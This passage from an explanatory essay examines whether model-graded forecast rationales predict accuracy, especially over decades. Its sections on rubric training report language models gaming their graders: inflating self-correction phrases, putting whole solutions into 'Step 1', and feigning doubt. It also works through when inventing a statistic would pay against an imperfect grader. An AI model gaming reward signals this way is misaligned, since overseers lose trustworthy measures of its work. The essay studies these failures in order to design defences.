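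EQMs include more penalties, but many depend on wording. In the tournament, writing that something "will not" happen was a sign of an overconfident forecaster. Someone who knows this can avoid the marker by writing "is very unlikely to" while still entering the same overconfident 1%.

### When the rubric is close to the answer

Rubrics work better as training targets when the criteria are tied closely to correct answers. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, wrote a separate rubric for each of about 16,000 mathematics problems. GPT-5 attempted each problem several times, then compared its correct and incorrect attempts to list useful steps and common mistakes. In a sample of 100 solutions from training, those with the right final answer had taken 74% of the recommended steps, compared with 25% for those with a wrong one. The correlation between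 rubric satisfaction and correctness was 0.62.

Training on these rubrics together with the correct answers also made models better at math. One model averaged 67.3% accuracy on six tests after training on answers alone, 69.0% with a single rubric score for the whole solution, and 72.5% with a separate score for each step.

The 0.62 is much higher than the 0.19 for EQMs and single forecasts, but the rubrics had a large advantage. GPT-5 wrote them knowing the right answer, which no one can do for a question about 2050. A correct proof also leads to a correct answer far more reliably than a sound analysis of a coup leads to a good Brier score.

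The models still learned ways to gain credit. After training with whole-solution scores, the average number of self-correcting phrases (such as "wait, actually") rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per solution. Xie and colleagues attribute solutions that go round in circles to the rubric, and these made up 48% of that model's attempts on a competition test. But by their definition, 57% of the original model's attempts already went round in circles, so the rise in self-correction is better evidence of gaming. In one version of the step-by-step method, the model also learned to put its entire solution into "Step 1", where it could get all the credit, and its average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

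In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader of its reasoning often adopted an informal "thinking-out-loud" style, perhaps because the grader treated self-questioning as a sign of care. A forecasting model might likewise learn to express doubt and describe revising its estimate without actually having revised it, because good forecasters write that way.

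### A forecaster trained on a rubric

The most direct evidence about forecasting is more encouraging. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on grades for its reasoning, without using outcomes. Another model, GLM-5.2, graded the forecaster's searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping, giving 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria per area. The reward was the average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or −1 if the grader found a serious violation such as an invented fact.

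The researchers tried two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, in two set-ups. In the ordinary set-up, the forecaster kept everything it had read in one growing text and got one grade at the end. In the other, it regularly summarized its findings and got a grade for each stretch of research. The table gives Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Some of the Polymarket figures are calculated from the reported gap to the market.

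| Set-up | Rubric training | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Ordinary | PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Ordinary | GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Summaries | None | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Summaries | PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Summaries | GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

Five of the eight comparisons with an untrained version show an improvement of more than 0.01, two show almost no change and one shows a clear decline. The best version beat GPT-5.5 on both sets of questions, though GPT-5.5 used the ordinary set-up. The market price was still better, at 0.134. The Polymarket questions all resolved within a week, and a difference of 0.015 on 126 questions could easily be luck. The improvement from 0.192 to 0.151 on ForecastBench is harder to attribute to luck.

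The training may have worked because the grader assessed the research while it was happening. To get a better grade for searching, the model had to search differently, which could change the forecast. Grading a rationale that a forecaster writes after choosing a number can't improve accuracy in this way. The results also come from one training run of limited length, so they don't show whether accuracy would have started to fall with more training, as quality did in the medical experiments.

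Chai and colleagues also examined 150 attempts by frontier AI agents at 30 live Polymarket questions, checking the agents' reasoning for errors such as overstating evidence. Attempts with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. The result also suggests that marking down these errors would not have identified the worse forecasts. With only 30 questions, though, the similar accuracy may be noise.

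### Training on outcomes

The alternative is to ignore the reasoning and train on questions that have resolved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model, using the negative Brier score as the reward. Honest probabilities earn the best average reward, and the model has no grader to write for. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early attempts at outcome training improved Brier scores by 5–10%. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, letting it search for its own evidence. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. Matching Claude is a good result for such a small model, although both scores are about what a constant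 forecast of 50% would earn on the usual Brier scale.

Outcomes are slow and noisy, though. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on live questions and must wait for each one to resolve before giving any reward. Luck can also favour an overconfident forecast over an honest one on any single question. A model that trains repeatedly on the same questions can learn how they resolved, and outcome training sometimes drives forecasts towards 0% and 100%.

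Rewarding the outcome also reinforces everything in the answer, good or bad. Xie and colleagues checked 1,000 mathematical solutions and found that 18% of the steps in solutions with the right answer were wrong, while 50% of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer were right. Luck must make this problem worse in forecasting. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu (2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

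Rewarding reasoning alone has the opposite problem. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that learned to judge other models' answers. Without a reward for the verdict, their verdicts were inconsistent with their reasoning. The researchers avoided this by multiplying the rationale's grade by the verdict's reward, so a model had to do well on both. A forecaster could train the same way on short-range questions, much as the hybrid group did in the tournament.

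Training a model only on outcomes, rather than on grades, should also make grades of its long-range forecast rationales more informative, because the model gets no practice at pleasing a grader. In that respect at least, its rationales are closer to those of the tournament volunteers.

### Keeping the rubric secret or changing it

Keeping the rubric secret probably helps against people who have few chances to experiment, but it does much less against a model in training. The models in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments had no access to the rubrics during training and learned to exploit them from the scores alone. To protect a rubric, its owner would also have to limit access to the scores. Even then, a forecaster could practise on a different model grader, since many graders reward the same qualities.

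Changing the rubric makes it harder to exploit but doesn't stop the decline. Yang, Guo and colleagues left out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always work. In science, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger grader gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but that score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. In medicine, the average rose only from 28.2% to 30.1%, and dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

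Overlapping criteria weaken this defence. If three criteria reward nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together worked better. This would matter for EQMs because several of them overlap. A grader could still score the full list in one request and leave markers out when calculating the composite, as the experiment did.

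Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested a method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers from one another. It did worse than leaving the weights alone, perhaps because it concentrated the pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit. The EQM composite sets its weights differently, from past accuracy, but it also relies heavily on a few markers. The weights that best predict accuracy when forecasters aren't writing for the grader may be the easiest to exploit when they are.

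### Graders held in reserve and opposing critics

A grader that plays no part in training can reveal over-optimization, as Claude did in the medical experiment. It should also use a different rubric from the one used in training, or none. Frontier models rated the trained answers favorably when they used the training rubric, but rated the original answers higher on overall quality. The grader also has to be kept out of decisions about which version to release. If a company tries 100 versions of its forecaster and releases the one this grader scores highest, it is selecting for the grader's score, just as it would by picking the best of 100 drafts.

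An opposing critic is a second model that looks for weaknesses in a rationale before the grader scores it. A critic could catch an error that a hurried grader might miss, such as a base rate taken from the wrong set of countries. But critics can also be persuasive and wrong. When Palta and colleagues gave people arguments for and against an answer, they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic is more likely to help if it has to point to something the grader can check.

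Adversarial methods may be more useful before grading starts. *RubricArmor* proposes attacking a rubric to find its defects and repairing them before any model trains on the rubric. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a general-purpose model grader with one trained on sound reasoning and deliberately altered versions of it. Models trained with the specialised grader averaged 54.9% on the study's tests, compared with 51.5% with the general-purpose one. Researchers could plant errors, such as a misread deadline, in good forecast rationales and train the grader to find them.

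### Penalties for unsupported claims

A model risks little by overclaiming if overclaiming isn't penalized. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that model graders gave high scores to responses that simply claimed to be correct. When a grader rescored the responses under instructions not to reward such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Chai and colleagues' penalty of −1 shows how a harsh rule changes the incentive. Suppose an honest stretch of research would earn 0.7, and an invented statistic would raise that to 0.8 if the grader missed it. If the grader catches it with probability d, the expected reward for inventing it is

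0.8 × (1 − d) − d = 0.8 − 1.8d

This is more than 0.7 only if d is below about 6%. If the grader gave a score of 0 instead of −1, inventing the statistic would be worthwhile as long as d was below 12.5%. A harsh penalty can therefore deter invention even when the grader misses most cases, but it also does more harm to forecasters who are falsely accused. A forecaster might respond by leaving out true but unusual evidence that the grader could mistake for an invention.

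Penalties work best on claims that a program or database can check. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, fixed checks of the intermediate steps led to better reasoning than a model grader did. In a forecast about 2050, a program can check last year's birth rate but not the claim that the trend will continue, and the forecast may depend on that claim.

### Checking the grades against new outcomes

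All these defences make gaming harder, but the only way to tell whether grades still predict accuracy is to check them against outcomes. A platform could keep asking its forecasters short-range questions, grade the rationales, and recalculate the correlation between grades and accuracy as the questions resolve. *WorldReasoner* (2026) offers a more detailed check for AI forecasters by scoring the outcome, the evidence and the reasoning separately. The reasoning score measures how many events the forecaster identified beforehand, out of those that mattered in hindsight.

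Such checks need a lot of data. Suppose the correlation between grades and the accuracy of individual forecasts falls from 0.19 to 0.09. Even if the old figure were exact and every forecast independent, detecting the fall with 80% probability would take about 750 new forecasts. Detecting a fall from 0.51 to 0.30 in the correlation across forecasters would take about 125 people or systems with at least ten rationales each. AI developers release new models every few months, and there are rarely 125 different models to compare.

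A platform also can't rely on the correlation alone. In the 2017 experiment, good practice and accuracy correlated equally strongly in every group, even though the process group had better-rated comments and worse forecasts. The platform should also track whether average grades rise over the years while average accuracy stays the same, and whether the forecasters whose grades rise fastest become more accurate.

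Forecasters may also behave differently on the short-range questions used to check whether grades predict accuracy. A forecaster has a reason to be accurate as well as to write well on a question that resolves next month, but on a question about 2050, only the grade will affect their income for decades. Grades could keep predicting accuracy on short-range questions while forecasters write purely for the grader on long-range ones. The platform can't hide which questions are long-range, because the deadline is part of the question.

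## Does a link found on short questions hold over decades?

Nobody has shown that the link holds over decades. The studies linking grades to accuracy used questions that stayed open for weeks or months, and no one appears to have compared graded rationales with outcomes ten or more years later. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, extending even ordinary track records to long-range questions is an open problem. The available evidence is indirect and concerns which reasoning habits would still help on a question about 2050, and how well people have forecast over longer periods.

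### Which habits would still help in 2050

Karvetski and colleagues wrote the EQMs to apply to any topic, but a habit that helps on every topic may still help only on short questions. Attention to the time remaining, which earns a large credit in the composite for forecasters, is a good example. On a question that closes in two weeks, it usually means noticing that there is too little time for anything to happen. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling to a coup in any given year. Over three months the chance is about 0.5%, and "there isn't enough time" is an excellent argument. Over the 24 years to the end of 2050, the chance is

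1 − 0.98²⁴ = 38%

Forecasters who combine a yearly rate with the length of the period will do well on both the short and the long question, while those who have learned that there is rarely enough time for an event to happen will do well only on the short one. A rationale from either group could earn the credit for timing.

The case for giving forecasters credit for agreeing with a teammate depends even more on tournaments being short. Questions resolved throughout the season, so teammates could learn whose judgment to trust. A team forecasting 2050 gets no such feedback, and its members may agree only because they have all read the same books.

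Other markers seem to apply at any horizon. A forecaster who presents evidence for only one side, or reduces a complicated situation to a single cause, is likely to miss something, and there is more to miss over 24 years than over two weeks. A mismatch between a rationale's text and its probability is also always a fault, although it is harder to spot at longer horizons. Few readers could say whether "migration will probably strain the coalition" fits a 15% or a 50% chance of collapse by 2050.

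These are only judgments, since nobody has fitted the weights to long-range outcomes, but they indicate how much of the grade is in doubt. Timing and agreement with teammates make up 29% of the combined weight of the forecaster composite's three largest credits and three largest penalties. The penalty for the inside view (reasoning only from the current situation) makes up another 14%, and recent forecasts of AI progress give reason to doubt it too.

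Forecasters who practice on short questions may also learn habits that no marker covers. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term predictions and possibly a bad one for long-term ones. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. The chance of 20 years passing without one is 67%. If that happened, a forecaster who said 0% every year would have a perfect record, slightly better than that of one who correctly said 2%.

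### Why two links do not make a chain

Suppose that grades have a correlation of 0.46 with short-range accuracy, as the EQM composite did in 2025, and that short-range accuracy has a correlation of 0.5 with long-range accuracy. The 0.5 is an assumption, because nobody has measured it. Their product, 0.23, is only the first term of the full formula for the correlation between grades and long-range accuracy:

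r(grade, long) = ab + p × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here a is 0.46, b is 0.5, and p is the correlation between grades and long-range accuracy among forecasters who are equally accurate on short questions (a partial correlation). With these numbers, the formula becomes

r(grade, long) = 0.23 + 0.77p

Since p can range from −1 to 1, the correlation between grades and long-range accuracy can be anywhere from −0.54 to almost exactly 1. It is 0.23 only if grades predict long-range accuracy solely through short-range accuracy (p = 0). In that case, the better-graded of two forecasters would be more accurate over the long range about 57% of the time. The correlation would fall to about zero if p were −0.3 and return to the original 0.46 if p were 0.3.

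A negative p may sound far-fetched, but a simple example produces one. Suppose accuracy depends on two independent habits. "Care" is the careful use of evidence, and "caution" is the habit of expecting little to change. Caution helps on short questions and hurts on long ones:

short-range accuracy = care + caution

long-range accuracy = care − caution

If care has a variance of 3 and caution a variance of 1, short-range and long-range accuracy have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose one grader rewards only care and another only caution, and both make enough random errors that their grades have a correlation of 0.46 with short-range accuracy. The two graders would appear equally good at picking accurate forecasters on short questions. But the grades for care would have a correlation of 0.46 with long-range accuracy, while the grades for caution would have a correlation of −0.46.

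There is reason to expect p to be positive, because short-range scores reflect luck as well as skill. Among forecasters with equal scores, those with better grades may be more skilled but less lucky. Suppose short-range scores have a correlation of 0.8 with underlying skill, and both grades and long-range accuracy are related to the scores only through that skill. The correlation between grades and long-range accuracy would then be 0.46 × 0.5 / 0.8² = 0.36. The effect of luck could outweigh a moderate bias towards caution, but no one has the long-range data to check.

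### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when an outcome takes years to appear. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. A surrogate can mislead even when it predicts the outcome and a treatment improves it. Heart attack survivors with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. More than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, as on the placebo, because the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the count of extra beats did not reveal.

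In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the final outcome. The equivalent requirement in the forecasting calculation is that p is zero.

The comparison is imperfect because the drugs changed patients, whereas using grades to choose between forecasters doesn't change the forecasters. Extra heartbeats remained a useful warning sign after the trial and failed only as a target for treatment. Selecting forecasters by grade is therefore safer than training them to earn higher grades. But doctors knew that the beats were a warning sign because researchers had followed patients until some of them died. Blood pressure likewise became a trusted surrogate after many trials had measured both it and strokes. Nobody has followed forecasters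 with graded rationales for long enough to test whether the grades predict accuracy over decades.

### How far ahead anyone can see

If no one could forecast decades ahead, there would be no skill for a grade to measure. In 2015, Tetlock came close to saying that no one can. He wrote, in a passage Sempere quotes, that there was no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out beyond the "excruciatingly obvious", and that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research had declined towards chance at five years.

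Later results were better for slow-changing topics. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports its results as AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On 25-year nuclear questions, the AUC was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. The specialists' lead on nuclear questions grew as the horizon lengthened. Border changes were harder to forecast even at five years, with an AUC of 0.86.

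These AUCs are high, but they measure only whether forecasters gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. A forecaster who gave 90% to every country that later got nuclear weapons and 80% to every country that didn't would have a perfect AUC, even though the 80% forecasts were far too high. The ordering may also have been fairly easy, since some countries were obvious candidates in 1988 and most were not. The follow-up attributes the high scores to a mix of easy questions and unusually skilled forecasters. Sempere notes that the experts' 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07, but if 7% of the events happened, someone who said 7% every time would do slightly better, with a score of 0.065.

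Because these events are rare, one more or one fewer can change the conclusions. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the results for imaginary histories and found that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

The study still matters for grading because it suggests that long-range skill can depend on knowing the subject, while the EQMs mostly describe general habits. A specialist and a generalist could write equally balanced rationales about a country's nuclear programme, each with a base rate and a counterargument, even if only the specialist knew which technical obstacle mattered. Their grades would be similar although the specialist was the better forecaster.

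Accuracy fell faster as the forecast horizon lengthened on topics where expertise had given no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. An expert advantage at five years may therefore be a sign that skill on the same topic will last longer. This evidence is tentative because it covers only two topics, and it concerns measured accuracy rather than grades.

A forecaster's skill can also differ between topics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Most of its technical predictions held up, including the rise of chatbots and AI agents, but most of its political and cultural ones, such as the internet splitting into separate ideological versions, did not. Nardo argues that extending trends works for AI capabilities but not for predicting how voters or governments will respond. A single grade for Kokotajlo's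 reasoning would have hidden this difference.

The closest available evidence that the quality of reasoning goes with long-range accuracy is a review by Dan Luu, cited by Sempere. Luu found that futurists with relatively accurate records knew their subjects deeply and tended to learn from past errors, while those who applied a few big ideas to everything generally did poorly. This fits the EQM penalty for oversimplification. But Luu reviewed predictions whose outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to find good reasoning behind the successes. Testing grades directly on old predictions is also difficult because many are too vague to score, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

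Tetlock's 1988 and 1997 forecasts avoid that vagueness. But a test of grades would also need the forecasters' written reasons, and the published results cover only their probabilities. It is unclear whether written reasons survive.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament on long-term risks is more promising because it rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* preserves some of the reasoning, giving arguments for higher and lower estimates alongside participants' forecasts of AI progress.

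Those forecasts also show how a disagreement that looks modest over one year becomes large over ten. Superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by between 6% and 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated between 34% and 91%. After one year, growth of 11% multiplies spending by 1.11 and growth of 34% multiplies it by 1.34. After ten years, the multiples are 2.8 and 19. When a rationale states its growth rate, readers can at least find the assumption on which the long-range forecast depends.

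Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extension. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving trends. Predicting little change tends to be accurate on such questions.

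The institute also compared participants' near-term accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Keeping only the most accurate quarter of participants would have left much the same disagreement about 2100.

This doesn't show that forecasting skill fails to transfer, since nobody knows which risk estimates are right. The participants may also have been too similar in accuracy, or the 38 questions too few, to reveal a pattern. But it does remove the hope that forecasters with good short-range records would converge on a long-range answer. As another example of disagreement, Sempere notes that Samotsvety, Sempere's own forecasting group, expected more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did.

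The near-term results also show that the same outlook can improve forecasts in one field and worsen them in another. Superforecasters expected slower technological progress than subject experts did in both AI and climate technology.

| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
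| Chance given to AI's actual result on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% | – |
| Chance of AI winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |

Superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. A grader that rewarded scepticism about rapid progress would have favoured the better forecasts on climate technology but the worse ones on AI.

### When past rates stop holding

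AI progress is the hardest case for a rubric that rewards reasoning from past rates. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI's AI agents solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that it took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines of computer code, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof-checking programs.

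A respectable rationale for 5% is easy to write. In the roughly 26 years since the prizes began in 2000, people had solved one of the seven problems, a rate of about 4% a year, and AI had solved none. That suggests about 2% for the half-year that remained, and a careful forecaster might raise it to 5% because the models were improving quickly. This rationale would probably get a high grade because it includes a base rate and a counterargument, accounts for the time remaining, and has text that matches its number.

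Suppose a rival had said 60% because the newest models had started to solve problems that professional mathematicians found hard. A rubric that penalizes inside views would have marked this rationale down for taking one, but the rival would have had the better Brier score, 0.16 compared with the careful forecaster's 0.90.

Base rates might have worked if forecasters had asked how often AI had recently outpaced careful predictions. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Reasoning from such surprises is also an outside view, and it would have led to a much higher number than 5%. On a marker for comparison classes, a rationale earns the same credit whether it lists past surprises or counts solved problems.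 To reward the better choice, the grader would have to know which class fitted the question, and expert forecasters had trouble judging that.

The miss has limits as evidence. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 5% twenty times should expect one of those events to happen. Suppose a reader was initially 90% sure that 5% was a sound estimate and thought there was a 10% chance that the sound estimate was 50%. After the event, the probability that 5% was sound falls to

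(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 47%

That is a large change in the reader's opinion, but it isn't conclusive. Other underestimates of AI support the same conclusion, but they aren't independent evidence, because one acceleration in AI progress could have caused many of them. The question was also short-range, so the miss can't show that good reasoning becomes less useful over longer periods. It does show what can happen when past rates stop holding, which is more likely over 24 years than over six months.

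A long-range forecast missed too. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054, about 28 years later than it did. However, long-range forecasts that resolve early are a biased sample. An early breakthrough can prove a 2054 forecast too late within two years, but nobody can prove it too early until 2054 has passed. Until then, the known errors will make cautious forecasters look worse than they may turn out to be.

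### The case for grading anyway

Supporters of grading can accept these doubts and reply that readers have to judge a forecast for 2050 by something. The usual alternatives are reputation, job title and a record on short questions, and each also needs evidence that it works over decades. Even without a study, it seems reasonable to prefer a forecaster who weighs the evidence on both sides over one who ignores half of it.

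Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) develop this argument further in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They point out that accuracy is an imperfect guide to understanding, because a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons, or wrong despite having identified the forces that matter. They therefore propose also measuring qualities that cannot be scored against outcomes, such as how insightful an explanation is. In one of their methods, Reciprocal Scoring, teams of top forecasters predict each other's judgments, which gives feedback within days even on a 25-year question. But they accept that agreement between teams may only reflect shared misconceptions. They would treat such measures as "imperfect proxies" and trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or predict outcomes.

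Some faults in reasoning need no such evidence, because they make a forecast worse whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a coup by 2040 and a 20% chance of one by 2050. The second probability can't be lower than the first, since any coup by 2040 is also a coup by 2050. The table shows the total Brier score for these two forecasts and for a corrected pair that gives 25% for both dates.

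| What happens | 30% and 20% | 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No coup by 2050 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| First coup between 2040 and 2050 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Coup by 2040 | 1.130 | 1.125 |

The corrected pair scores better in all three cases, so a grader can mark down the original without waiting until 2050. The same applies to any set of probabilities that contradict one another. Checking consistency is the most reliable way to grade long-range forecasts, but it misses most of the differences between forecasters. For example, a forecaster who says 5% for both dates is as consistent as one who says 50% for both.

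For everything else in a grade, we lack evidence on how quickly its link with accuracy weakens as the horizon grows. Karger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one yet knew how fast such links would fade. The next group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resolves in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' short-range accuracy with their accuracy over five to eight years. Researchers could also grade the surviving 2022 rationales and test whether the grades predict the 2030 results. They would need to finish grading before the outcomes are known, because a model trained after 2030 could have the answers in its training data.
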